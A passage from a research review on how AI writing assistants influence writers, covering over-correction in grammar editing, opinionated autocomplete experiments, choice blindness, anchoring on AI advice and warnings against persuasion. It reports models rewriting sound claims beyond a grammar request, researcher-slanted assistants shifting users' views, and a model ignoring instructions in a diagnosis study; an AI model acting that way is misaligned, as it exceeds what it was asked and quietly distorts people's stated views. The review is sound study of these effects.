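which gives precision more weight than recall. Suppose a draft contains ten errors. An editor who fixes nine of them but makes nine needless changes scores 0.55. An editor who fixes only five and touches nothing else scores 0.83. *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) gives the rationale, which is that a wrong suggestion does more harm than a missed error.

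General-purpose language models tend to change more than the errors when they proofread. In 2023, *Is ChatGPT a Highly Fluent Grammatical Error Correction System?* found that systems that strayed further from minimal edits produced more fluent sentences. The commercial checker Grammarly also over-corrected more than two specialised research systems did. According to *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026), newer models still systematically rewrite sound passages when given a plain request such as "Correct the grammatical errors", swapping in synonyms and rephrasing clauses for no benefit.

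That paper suggests that the request is partly at fault because it states a goal without specifying which edits are allowed. This fits the contrast between the two grammar prompts above, since "Do not change anything else" limits the edits and "Revise this essay for grammar" doesn't. The comparison isn't controlled, however, because the models, texts and measures all differed.

Another remedy is to run the same correction several times and keep only the edits that recur. *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) reports that this reduces needless changes. It should work well against random rewording, but less well against edits the model makes consistently, such as always deleting "perhaps", because those edits will recur and be kept.

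Over-correction scores also weight all needless edits equally, so changing "big" to "large" counts as much as changing "might" to "will". The scores therefore measure how readily a model goes beyond a request to fix grammar, but not how often it changes a claim.

No published test seems to answer the analyst's question directly. Researchers would need to give sound drafts to a current commercial assistant, or to the checker built into a word processor, with a plain request to proofread, and then count the altered claims in the tracked changes. The essay study used small, cheap models that were already behind their makers' best. Larger models may follow instructions more closely, but in the summarising studies a much larger Claude model still changed the certainty of more than half of its texts.

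### Essays about money and happiness

Abdulhai and colleagues randomly assigned people to write an essay on money and happiness either alone or with access to GPT-4o-mini. They used an LLM to label each essay as for, against or neutral.

The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users of the model than among people who wrote alone. This is a relative increase, so if 30% of the essays written alone had been neutral, about 51% of the heavy users' essays would have been. The paper's introduction calls it "a 70% change in the argumentative stance", which readers could easily misread as 70% of the essays changing position.

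Abdulhai and colleagues report no such rise among the 28 people who used the model lightly or not at all. These people's essays resembled the ones written alone, both on the embedding map and in how strongly the writers felt the essays were in their own voice. The researchers take this as evidence that using a model to look things up avoids the distortion.

Neither result is a clean causal estimate, because participants chose how heavily to use the model. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge on their project page that the results depend on this choice. If the heavy users held weaker views to begin with, they would have written more neutral essays even without the model. Comparing all 55 people who had access with all 45 who did not would avoid this problem, but the paper divides them into three groups.

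One printed transcript shows how hard it is to assign responsibility. A heavy user first asked for ideas, and the model listed ten angles on the question. The user then requested an introduction arguing that people need money for basic needs but that money alone can't bring true happiness. The finished essay took that neutral position, as the user had dictated. The model's list may have suggested the position, or the user may have held it all along.

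The light users are an imperfect stand-in for people who use a model only for proofreading. Participants counted as light users if they estimated that the model had written less than 40% of their essay, and the researchers checked these estimates against the transcripts. Twelve of the 55 refused to let the model write any of it. Others asked it for arguments or criticism, which goes beyond mechanical use. The instructions also told people who didn't normally use such models to treat this one as "a writing partner".

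One light user pasted in a draft and asked for improvements for "clarity of thought", which is close to asking for an edit. The draft had concluded that, in one sense, "money is not needed for happiness". In the final essay, money was "not strictly necessary". That is a weaker claim, though the transcript doesn't show whether the writer or the model added "strictly". A change this small would hardly show up in a comparison of whole groups' essays.

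### Do the edits lean the same way?

If edits soften some claims and harden others at random, the effects may largely cancel out across many writers, but a consistent lean would not. Most of Gemma's rewritten posts about feminism were more favourable than the originals, which is one sign that such leans exist. Christian Daily International's *AI editing tools could shift public opinion by quietly rewriting users' words* reports a warning from what appears to be the same research, from the universities of Oxford and Potsdam, that the cumulative effect could reshape public opinion at scale. That would require many people to post the edited versions and many readers to respond to the difference. Rewriting a post also gives a model much more freedom than correcting its punctuation does.

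Abdulhai and colleagues think the models' edits favour self-driving cars. They cite their examples and a rise in positive words, which increased by 37% to 54% in the general revisions. But negative words also increased, by 24% to 38%, so the change could equally reflect more emotional language overall. In the three printed grammar edits, the model weakened the enthusiast's claims as well as the sceptic's. All 86 essays were about one technology, so the study can't show whether the same models would favour one side on abortion or taxes.

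The evidence for a drift in style is stronger. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) tested a range of rewriting requests and, according to Chen and Chen, found that rewriting by models reduced variation in the complexity of people's writing by 21% to 50%. Even its grammar prompt asked for "other revisions that are necessary", so this too is evidence about rewriting rather than proofreading. Chen and Chen also cite an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues in which a model's suggestions shifted Indian writers towards Western styles, but those writers were accepting suggestions as they composed, which is a form of co-writing.

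Strict proofreading seems to affect vocabulary less. After ChatGPT's release, words typical of AI became much more common in peer reviews at machine-learning conferences. Liang (2026), in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*, found that proofreading alone could not explain the increase.

### Which edits carry risk

Most corrections of spelling and agreement are safe. The dangerous edits involve short words that set how strong or broad a claim is. The examples below come from gpt-5-mini's three printed grammar edits.

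| What changed | Student's draft | Grammar edit | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge | The cars "will be" more of a hindrance than a help | They "are likely to be" | Less certain |
| Quantifier | "upwards of 33,000" deaths | "roughly 33,000" | No longer a minimum |
| Causal verb | Distraction "can influence" bad driving | It "can lead to" speeding | A firmer causal link |
| Scope | The main cause of "these incidents" | The main cause of "many of these incidents" | Covers fewer crashes |
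| Reason or condition | Good for the environment, "as they would be electric" | "if self-driving cars are electric" | A reason became a condition |
| Strength of a concession | "One point to support" the cars | "One strong argument in favor" | The other side looks stronger |

The same list should also include comparisons and negatives because, as the reversed "perks" and "cons" show, a single swap in one of them can turn a reason for a conclusion into a reason against it.

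In almost every row, the student's words were already grammatical. This suggests a test for a writer reviewing tracked changes. If the original wording was correct, the edit isn't a correction, and the writer can ask what else it did. For example, "A ban might help some pupils" contains no error, so a proofreader has no reason to change "might" or "some".

The test is harder to apply when an edit both corrects an error and changes the meaning. The student who wrote about "these incidents" had written "The main cause of these incidents are". The model corrected "are" to "is" but also added "many of" to the sentence. A writer who saw that the verb needed fixing might accept both changes.

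Some errors can't be fixed without choosing a meaning. If the analyst types "The ban improve scores", the assistant could correct it to "The ban improved scores", which describes what happened in one study, or "The ban improves scores", which is a general claim. Punctuation can also change the meaning. "The ban helped pupils who were struggling" means the ban helped some pupils, but a comma after "pupils" makes it a claim about all of them. Even a perfect proofreader, human or machine, would have to guess which meaning the analyst intended or ask her.

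## Does writing with an opinionated assistant change the writer's mind?

Writing with an opinionated assistant modestly changes the writer's mind when the assistant offers one-sided sentences while the person is still composing. The main evidence comes from experiments with assistants that researchers set up to favour one side of an issue. Proofreading is different because the writer has already put a view into words. No experiment seems to have measured whether correcting the written view also changes what the writer believes.

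### A post about social media

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to reply to a mock Reddit discussion about whether social media is good for society. A randomly chosen third wrote alone. The others had an assistant running on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, with hidden instructions to explain either why social media is good or why it is bad. When a writer paused for about a second and a half, the assistant suggested a continuation of their sentence in grey text, which they could accept word by word with the tab key.

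In early trials, the model tended to follow writers who argued strongly for the other side. The researchers therefore inserted a second hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. With both instructions, 86% of the complete sentences the model suggested supported the intended side. An ordinary assistant has no such instruction, so its suggestions may drift towards whatever the writer already thinks.

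Five hundred judges then labelled the sentences in the posts. People who wrote alone argued that social media is good in 28% of their sentences and bad in 38%. Jakesch and colleagues report that people with an assistant were about twice as likely to argue its side. That figure comes from a logistic regression, so it is probably an odds ratio. If so, about 44% of sentences were favourable when the assistant favoured social media, and about 55% were critical when it opposed social media. The overall effect on the posts was d = 0.5.

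Convenience explains some of the assistant's influence, since people who finished in under 160 seconds wrote the most slanted posts. But posts by people who took four to six minutes also leaned towards the assistant's side (d = 0.34), and participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested text.

Later in the session, the researchers asked everyone whether social media is good for society. Of the people who had used the favourable assistant, 45% said yes, compared with 35% of those who had written alone (d = 0.22). The critical assistant moved opinions about as far in the other direction (d = 0.19). So the posts shifted more than twice as far as their writers' opinions. If the same held for the analyst, an opinionated assistant would shift her memo more than her own opinion.

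Jakesch and colleagues asked participants after the task what they had believed beforehand, because stating a view before the task might have committed them to it. Random assignment should have made these recollections about the same in every group, but the assistant shifted them by 14% of a standard deviation. Some participants may therefore have misremembered their earlier view as closer to their new one, which would keep them from noticing that they had changed their mind.

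### More topics, and a list of the same arguments

Much of the same team ran a larger test, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. A news report on the research, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), describes two experiments with 2,582 participants in total.

In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Some received suggestions of about 24 words each from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had told to favour the tests. Afterwards, these people favoured the tests by almost half a point more, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote alone. That is about twice the shift among readers of the deliberately liberal history summary, but the topics and questions differed too much to show that writing with an assistant is more persuasive than reading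 its summaries.

A third group, who read a fixed list of the assistant's arguments and then wrote without help, provides a better comparison. The list had a weaker effect than the suggestions, so the arguments alone don't explain the whole shift. However, the timing also differed. People saw the list once, before they started, while the suggestions kept appearing right where the writer was looking. The news reports don't give the size of the list's effect, which would be the more useful figure for someone who uses AI only to read summaries.

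About 30% of the people with an assistant accepted none of its suggestions, and Dolan reports that their opinions shifted too. Williams-Ceci's own wording, that attitudes shifted "even including" these people, is less definite and could describe an average across everyone. If these people did shift as a group, the result is striking, because they were probably more likely to disagree with the assistant in the first place.

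The second experiment recorded people's opinions weeks before they wrote, which filled the main gap in the 2023 study. It had 1,097 participants, used the newer GPT-4, and covered the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The assistant leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others. People who saw its suggestions shifted from their earlier opinions towards the assistant's position, while the control group's opinions did not shift.

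Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes what one of these writers saw after typing only "In my view". The assistant completed the sentence with the claim that America should make the death penalty illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment's ban on cruel and unusual punishment. The suggestion supplied both a position and a reason for it, neither of which a proofreader should supply.

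### What the writers noticed

Most people did not notice the slant. In the social media experiment, only 10% of those whose view matched the assistant's noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced. Among those who disagreed with it, 30% noticed, but more than half still called the suggestions balanced and reasonable. Science News reports that about three-quarters of the people with an assistant in the later experiments said the same.

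Most participants also denied that the assistant had influenced them. In the social media experiment, 34% of those who agreed with the assistant said it had inspired or changed their argument, compared with about 20% of those who disagreed. Those who denied it may have been right, since the assistant raised the share who approved of social media by only ten percentage points, and many participants would probably have given the same answer without it. The evidence that participants missed the slant is firmer, because the researchers had made the suggestions one-sided, so anyone who called them balanced was mistaken.

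In their second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some people about the assistant's bias before the task and told others about it afterwards. Neither approach reduced the shift in opinion, though the researchers had expected warnings to help. The 1,097 participants were divided among several groups, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit.

Mor Naaman, the senior researcher, told Scientific American that his team had specifically said the AI would be, or had been, biased. News reports describe the warning differently. Science News compares it to the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, while Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* describes it as a warning about misinformation. The difference matters because it would be no surprise if such a general notice failed.

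Telling people afterward that the assistant was biased did not move their opinions back. If they had changed their minds because they trusted the assistant, learning about the bias should have at least partly reversed the change. By then, they may have regarded the arguments as their own.

### Why writing might change a view

The simplest explanation is that the assistant mentions a harm or benefit the writer had not considered, and the writer finds it convincing. A second is self-persuasion, in which people find arguments they produce or develop themselves more convincing than other people's. A third is self-perception. People without a firm view work out what they think partly from their own behaviour, so someone who has written three sentences in favour of testing may conclude that she supports it.

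Williams-Ceci also mentions cognitive dissonance, in which people change their opinion to match what they have written. She told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to separate these explanations, but some of the results favour one over another.

The list's weaker effect suggests that exposure is not the whole explanation. Self-perception could still explain the reported shift among people who accepted no suggestions. None of the assistant's words ended up in their essays, but the suggestions could have changed what they wrote in their own words.

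*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in 1,291 writing sessions from the social media experiment. When the assistant suggested text about a topic, such as addiction or bullying, the odds that a person would write about that topic in their own words were 1.65 times as high. This figure probably overstates the assistant's influence. Each suggestion was a continuation of what the writer had already typed, so someone already writing about addiction would have received more suggestions about addiction.

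Comparing randomly assigned groups avoids that problem. People with the critical assistant devoted more of their posts to addiction, bullying and loneliness than people who wrote alone, and those with the favourable assistant wrote more about global connections. However, this comparison includes text that people accepted from the assistant.

Bhat and colleagues also interviewed 19 people while replaying their writing sessions to them. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted suggestions that criticized it because "they weren't wrong". Another accepted a general sentence and then added personal experience to explain why they agreed with it. A third disagreed with a suggestion and argued against it, which meant they still wrote about the topic it raised.

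Several interviewees said they were in control because they could reject or edit any suggestion. One recognised that they had moved away from a neutral position but was comfortable with that because they could always reverse the change. Bhat and colleagues point out that the writers chose which suggestions to keep but had no control over which ideas they were shown.

These accounts fit self-persuasion best, because a writer can develop a suggested idea without accepting any of the suggested text. Bhat and colleagues draw the same connection but say their work is not strictly causal. They also caution that the persuasive effect may depend on the assistant being opinionated.

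Jakesch and colleagues also argue against simple exposure because the posts leaned towards the assistant's side from the first sentence instead of moving there gradually. This is weak evidence, because accepting the assistant's text could tilt the first sentence before the writer's opinion had changed.

### Defending an answer you never gave

A proofread changes a claim after the writer has made it. The closest evidence on how people respond to such a change comes from research on choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that they are looking at something other than what they chose.

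In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a Swedish park to rate their agreement with twelve moral statements on a scale of 1 to 9. Half rated general principles, and the rest rated statements on issues then in the news, such as whether governments should be allowed to monitor e-mail and internet traffic on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism.

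The questionnaire was on a clipboard, with some of the statements on a slip of paper lightly glued to the first page. When people folded that page over the back, the slip stuck to the clipboard and exposed the opposite statements underneath, still beside the original ratings. Someone who had agreed that governments should be forbidden to monitor e-mail now appeared to agree that they should be permitted to. The researchers then asked people to read out and explain three of their answers, two of which had been reversed.

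Sixty-nine percent of participants accepted at least one reversal, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. Three raters judged the arguments without knowing what each person had originally answered. Participants who noticed a reversal mostly assumed they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale.

People who said they generally held strong moral opinions were no better at noticing the reversals. People who rated a statement more extremely noticed its reversal more often, but they still missed almost a third of the reversals when their ratings were at the ends of the scale. Politically active people caught more reversals when the statements concerned current issues than when they concerned general principles.

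Another experiment, *Self-delivered misinformation*, altered three questionnaire answers for each of 54 people. Participants corrected 61% of the alterations, but 72% of participants missed at least one. The second figure is more relevant to someone checking a long memo, because a writer who catches most of the altered claims still signs a memo that contains the others.

If a councillor asks the analyst why her memo says that a ban "will help pupils", she might explain why it will, without remembering that her draft said "might help some pupils". This is very close to what Hall and colleagues asked their participants to do. But those participants had no reason to suspect that anyone had changed their answers, whereas the analyst asked for corrections, may see each one marked, and has spent a week on the question.

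Hall and colleagues altered answers by an average of 4.4 points on the nine-point scale. Changing "might" to "will" is a much smaller alteration, so it is probably harder to notice, but adopting it would also change the analyst's view less.

It is also unclear how long a reversed view lasts. Hall and colleagues suggest that some of the new attitudes might have persisted if they had not explained the trick, but they did not test this. Defending a claim for a minute in a park is only weak evidence of a changed opinion.

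### When the draft is already finished

*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing an AI edit of a finished opinion. In its main study, 1,501 British adults gave their views on three political proposals, first as a rating, then as bullet points and finally as a paragraph. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote its own paragraph from one of these versions. Sometimes the model received the person's finished paragraph and a request to "improve" or "rewrite" it without changing its length. Nobody told the models to favour a side.

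The researchers asked people to edit the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion. People changed it only 23% of the time, and they preferred it to their own paragraph 63% of the time. These averages include paragraphs that the models wrote from only a rating, but the pattern was similar when the models started from a finished paragraph. For every type of input, people edited fewer than 30% of the AI's paragraphs and preferred the AI's version more than half the time.

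A separate group of readers rated both versions without knowing that AI was involved. On 100-point scales, the AI versions made writers seem 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident. Across the 20 qualities rated this way, the average change was 10.5 points when the model had only a rating, 6.0 when it improved a finished paragraph, and 4.8 when it rewrote one. Proofreading should change less than improving or rewriting does, though Abdulhai and colleagues found that even grammar edits can alter claims.

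Most writers said they would not want AI to make their political views seem more extreme. In a follow-up study, warning people that it tends to do this did not reliably change how often they edited the text or which version they preferred.

About half of the people who preferred the AI's paragraph said it reflected their opinion better than the one they had written. They may have understated their views, which the model then stated more accurately, or they may have accepted a stronger, well-written version of their opinion. Röttger and colleagues' results can't show which explanation is right, because they cover how readers saw the writers and which paragraphs the writers chose, not whether the writers' opinions changed.

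| Experiment | What the person had already written | Direction of the change | Effect on the person's own view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jakesch and colleagues | Part of a post | Set by the researchers | About 0.2 standard deviations |
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | Part of an essay | Set by the researchers | Almost half a point out of five |
| Hall and colleagues | A finished answer | Always reversed | Many defended the reversed answer, with no later measurement |
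| Röttger and colleagues | A rating, bullet points or a finished paragraph | Left to the model | Not reported |

The analyst has an assistant lightly correct a finished text, and nobody has deliberately slanted the corrections. None of these experiments measured writers' views after that kind of help. How much of the co-writing evidence applies to her depends on which explanation is right.

If the assistant changes minds mainly by introducing arguments, a strict proofread should have little effect, because it introduces none. Self-persuasion should also be weaker, because a writer who has finished the memo has no reason to develop the assistant's version of a claim. She may have a reason if she corrects the memo in stages. If the assistant changes "might" to "will" in her second paragraph and she then writes a third explaining how the ban will help, she is building on its claim much as the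 interviewees did. A grammar checker that corrects each sentence as she types would make this more likely.

Self-perception applies most directly to proofreading. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) cites earlier research in which people who tailored a message to an audience later remembered and judged its subject in line with what they had written. The paper suggests that a model's wording could affect people in the same way once it is part of their own text. The analyst might reread her memo six months later, see that a ban "will help pupils", and assume that was her own conclusion. Nobody seems to have tested this with proofread text.

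Even if writers adopt edited claims, those claims may not all lean the same way, and the grammar edits to the student essays didn't all lean the same way. But Jakesch and colleagues point out that their participants used an assistant only once, while people use real assistants repeatedly, so a weak but consistent lean would have more chances to influence the writer.

Naaman told Science News that he turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts, so he knows the "seed" of the idea is his. The analyst also writes before she asks for corrections, but by then the assistant has already found and summarised the studies behind her view.

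## Do expertise, thinking first or warnings protect people?

Expertise, thinking first and warnings each reduce an AI's influence in some experiments, but none of them does so reliably. They work best when people can see what the AI is claiming and have something to check it against, and worst when the AI leaves something out. Omissions are a large part of the risk when people use AI only for research summaries and proofreading, but most of the experiments tested other uses, such as suggested labels, diagnoses or political arguments.

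### Policy experts and a model's labels

The four policy specialists in *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024) are the experts whose work most resembles the analyst's. They read interviews about India's AI policy and tagged each paragraph with whichever of 20 topics applied. Each expert tagged one interview alone, and checked and corrected GPT-4's tags for another.

The experts' agreement with the model averaged 0.44 when they worked alone and 0.72 when they had seen its tags, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also worked more than twice as fast with the tags. Choi and colleagues conclude that the experts became anchored to the model's output. Some of the extra agreement may have been sensible, since an expert can see a good tag she hadn't thought of. But experts working alone chose 44% of the model's tags, while those who had seen the tags kept 71%, so the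 finished analysis depended heavily on whether the experts saw the model's tags first.

The sample was only four people, and their results differed widely. One expert's agreement with the model barely changed, from 0.60 to 0.62. Another's rose from 0.29 to 0.84, and that expert was interrupted throughout the task.

In an earlier stage of the study, two of the four experts drew up a list of topics with the model's list in front of them, and two worked without it. The pair with the list mostly merged or deleted the model's topics instead of adding their own. The final list, which all four agreed on, included five topics that the model had missed but the unaided pair considered important, among them policing and surveillance. The experts worked from their own assigned interviews, which may explain part of the difference, but people who start from a list tend to edit what is on it.

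Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, found a similar influence among 410 non-expert crowdworkers. The workers labelled excerpts from conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccines. When five people labelled each excerpt unaided, their majority verdicts included 40% of GPT-4's labels. When other workers saw GPT-4's suggestions first, their majority verdicts included 81% to 87%.

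The suggestions changed what a researcher would have concluded. "Basing decisions on data" was the rarest of three personal motives for vaccination when workers had no suggestions, with 4 mentions in 200 excerpts, but it tied for second place with 19 mentions when they had them. Workers felt more confident with the suggestions but were no faster. They did about as well with or without them on questions that checked whether they understood the task.

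### Doctors and spin

Labels are very different from summaries, and the best evidence on how wording affects trained readers predates chatbots. Boutron and colleagues (2014), in *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results*, studied "spin", reporting that makes a treatment look more beneficial than the results show. They chose published cancer trials whose main result was not statistically significant but whose abstracts still promoted the treatment, and rewrote each abstract without the spin. Their participants were 300 clinicians who ran trials, published them or reviewed grants, and each was randomly assigned to read one of the two versions.

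Clinicians rated how likely the treatment was to benefit patients on a scale from 0 to 10. Those who read the spun abstracts gave an average rating of 3.6, compared with 2.9 for those who read the rewritten ones. Both groups were doubtful, and the difference of 0.71 is imprecise, with a margin of error from 0.07 to 1.35. The clinicians who read the spun abstracts also rated the trial as less rigorous and were more interested in reading the full paper. They seem to have sensed a weakness but still thought better of the treatment than the other group did.

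People wrote this spin, but some of it resembles the errors in AI summaries. The ASCO Post's *Abstract 'Spin' Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome* lists examples such as leaving out the main result, reporting only the favourable secondary results and choosing flattering language.

Training probably reduces the effect of spin. In *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin” in health news*, Boutron and colleagues found that spin in news stories raised patients' and caregivers' ratings of a treatment by 1.7 to 2.3 points, two to three times the effect on clinicians. But news stories leave more room for exaggeration than the abstracts the clinicians read, so training may not explain the whole difference.

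A Japanese trial suggests that experts need to see the main result to catch an overstated conclusion. For *Physician characteristics associated with proper assessment of overstated conclusions in research abstracts* (2019), Tsujimoto, Aoki and colleagues gave primary care doctors abstracts with or without an overstated conclusion, and added the main result wherever the original had left it out. The doctors, who could compare the conclusion with the numbers above it, generally judged the abstracts soundly. Readers can't make that comparison with an AI summary that gives only the conclusion.

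Tsujimoto and colleagues also looked at which doctors did best. The table shows the share of doctors who rated a conclusion's validity below 5 out of 10, calculated from the study's counts.

| Doctors | Overstated conclusion | Sound conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Had led clinical research | 67% | 50% |
| Had not | 49% | 40% |

Doctors who had led research caught more of the overstatements, but they also marked down half of the sound conclusions, so much of their advantage came from being harsher in general. The odds of spotting an overstatement fell by about a third with each ten years since graduation, perhaps because older doctors had trained before Japanese medical schools taught students how to appraise evidence. The analyst's years in a county education department may therefore protect her less than a course in reading studies would.

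Professionals may also lean on AI less in ordinary work than in experiments. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, specialists who had a chatbot's help before consultations wrote notes that were indistinguishable from those of specialists without it. But those doctors could question their patients, which is a better check on a summary than most readers have.

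### How researchers test for anchoring

In a classic anchoring experiment described by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in 1974, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at either 10 or 65, then estimated what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65, even though the number on the wheel was irrelevant to the question.

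An AI's answer usually carries some information, so moving towards it can be reasonable. To separate good use of advice from anchoring, researchers include cases in which the AI is wrong. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) did this with questions that participants knew enough to answer correctly, and varied the time allowed from 10 to 25 seconds to see whether more time helped people move away from a wrong answer.

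Researchers can also record an answer before and after the advice. For numerical answers, the usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (AI's answer − first answer)

If the analyst guesses that a ban adds one month of learning, reads a summary that gives three months and settles on two, the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the summary, and 1 means she adopted its figure. For yes-or-no answers, *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes a simpler measure, the switch fraction, which is how often people replace their first answer with the AI's.

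*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which people gave advice an average weight of about 0.3. A weight of 0.5 would generally make sense for well-meant, independent advice, so by this standard people often rely on advice too little.

Their own study tested 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimates. The AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own earlier one. The experts became more accurate overall, but at a rate of about 7% they replaced a correct estimate after seeing a wrong one from the AI. Experts with more experience relied on the AI less. Those under time pressure relied on it more, and so did those who felt more confident while using it, so feeling confident is a poor sign of having judged independently.

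### Thinking first

Many careful users think first and consult the AI afterwards. One German trainee doctor interviewed for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* described using a model to see which diagnoses they had missed, and said, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded."

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, give a reason to doubt that people can keep their own judgement separate from an AI's. Their participants saw twelve faces for half a second and said whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. They then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but the AI classified about 65% of all sets as more sad. Glickman and Sharot had trained it on the answers of earlier participants, who chose "sad" 53% of the time,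 and the training amplified that slight bias.

Participants changed 33% of the answers that the AI disagreed with. In a separate test, people who saw no second answer changed about 4% of theirs.

Participants' first answers also shifted, which matters more for anyone who relies on thinking first. Before working with the AI, participants classified 50% of the sets as sad. While working with it, they classified 56% as sad on average, and 61% in the final block, even though they gave each of these answers before seeing the AI's answer to the same set. They had picked up its bias toward "sad" from earlier rounds. If the same happens with summaries, earlier summaries may already have influenced the view the analyst forms before opening the assistant.

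That is a big assumption. People saw the twelve faces for only half a second, so they had little to rely on, and they went through 300 rounds with an AI that was always biased in the same direction. The analyst, however, can reread a study, and the errors in her summaries may not all favour one side.

### Judging before or after the advice

Glickman and Sharot's participants always answered first, so their experiment can't show whether doing so helped. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's verdicts along with each image, and eight saw them only after recording their own.

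When the AI flagged a finding, 71% of the first group's diagnoses agreed with it, compared with 65% of the second group's. Judging first took no longer on average. It seemed to help when the AI was wrong and hurt when it was right, but both differences were small, and they are uncertain because only 19 people took part.

The radiologists who judged first changed only about 5% of the diagnoses on which they and the AI disagreed, compared with a third in the experiment with faces. They avoided the AI's errors mostly by ignoring it, even though it was more accurate than they were overall. This seems to be common among professionals. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) reports that thinking first reduces people's reliance on wrong advice, but that experts who think first are less likely to use advice that is better than their own judgement.

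Seeing the AI's verdicts early raised agreement with them from 65% to 76% for findings that were not urgent, but only from 65% to 67% for critical ones. The researchers thought of this comparison after seeing their results, so it is tentative. But it would fit the analyst's situation, since she might check carefully whether phone bans raised scores and give less thought to which districts the schools were in.

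Other experiments found little difference between seeing the AI's advice immediately and seeing it after making a judgment. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalyses one in which online participants predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. The results were similar in both orders. The reanalysis suggests that judging first can improve how people use advice without necessarily helping them tell which advice to trust.

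In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 doctors to consult a customised GPT-4 either before or after diagnosing difficult cases. Doctors who consulted it before scored 85% overall and those who consulted it after scored 82%, not a significant difference. Both groups beat the 75% that doctors scored with ordinary resources. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI's opinion first did about 9% better.

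One possible reason is that the AI's second opinion was not independent. The doctors who diagnosed first had to paste in their answers with the case. Everett and colleagues had told the model to analyse the case before considering those answers, but the transcripts suggested that it often didn't. Anyone who gives an assistant their view before asking for its own may get the same view back. The analyst would run this risk if she uploaded a draft that favoured a ban and asked for more studies on the subject.

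People can also anchor on their own first judgement. In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, doctors who had listed possible diagnoses before using a medical model tended to stick to their own list, though their expertise also helped them discard the model's bad suggestions. *From Evidence to Decision* explores a way to avoid anchoring on either the person's first judgement or the AI's recommendation, in which the AI supplies evidence for and against whatever hypothesis the person is considering but recommends nothing itself.

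Few people will do this kind of work unprompted, but tools can make them do it. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites studies in which prompting users to deliberate reduced overreliance. Users rated the tools with these prompts worse, which gives companies a reason not to build them.

### A warning that halved persuasion

The most encouraging evidence on warnings comes from *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, September 2026). Across two studies, 3,208 Americans talked to a chatbot instructed to change their minds about a political issue. GPT-4.1 discussed housing policy in one study, and Grok 4.5 discussed one of fifteen topics, such as traditional family ties, in the other. Before the conversation, some participants read a short warning that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be prompted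 to persuade, and may emphasise one side of an issue.

Without the warning, people's opinions moved about 8.4 points out of 100 toward the chatbot's position. The warning cut that movement by 48%, with a margin of error from 37% to 59%. It did not significantly reduce people's general trust in AI.

The 8.4 points probably overstate how persuasive the chatbots were. The chatbots argued against each person's initial answer unless it was near the middle, and people who give extreme answers often give milder ones when asked again. This doesn't undermine the comparison between warned and unwarned participants, but it means the warning may have removed more than half of the real persuasion. On the other hand, warned participants may have guessed that the researchers wanted them to resist and reported less change than they felt. The housing study partly guarded against this by including a decision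 about where to donate $100.

Some participants in the second study also learned which side the chatbot would take, but this made no detectable difference. The warning may therefore have made people more resistant in general without helping them find the weak points in an argument. If so, it could also make them resist good arguments, a question Orchinik and Rand leave to later research.

### Alerts on search results

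*Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect* (2017) tested whether warnings protect people from biased search rankings. Epstein, Robertson and colleagues repeated their earlier experiment on rankings and elections with 3,600 people from 39 countries. With no alert, biased rankings increased the favoured candidate's support by 39%. An alert about the bias cut this to 22%, and a more detailed one to 14%. Only alternating the candidates' pages in the results eliminated the effect.

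The alerts also led people to spend more time on lower-ranked results and to click on them more often. The missing viewpoint was a few lines down the same list, and the alerts gave people a reason to read it.

Epstein and colleagues could give such an alert because they had arranged the biased rankings themselves. Nobody has checked which studies the analyst's assistant left out, so it could honestly display only a general notice that its selection may be incomplete.

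### Labels on summaries

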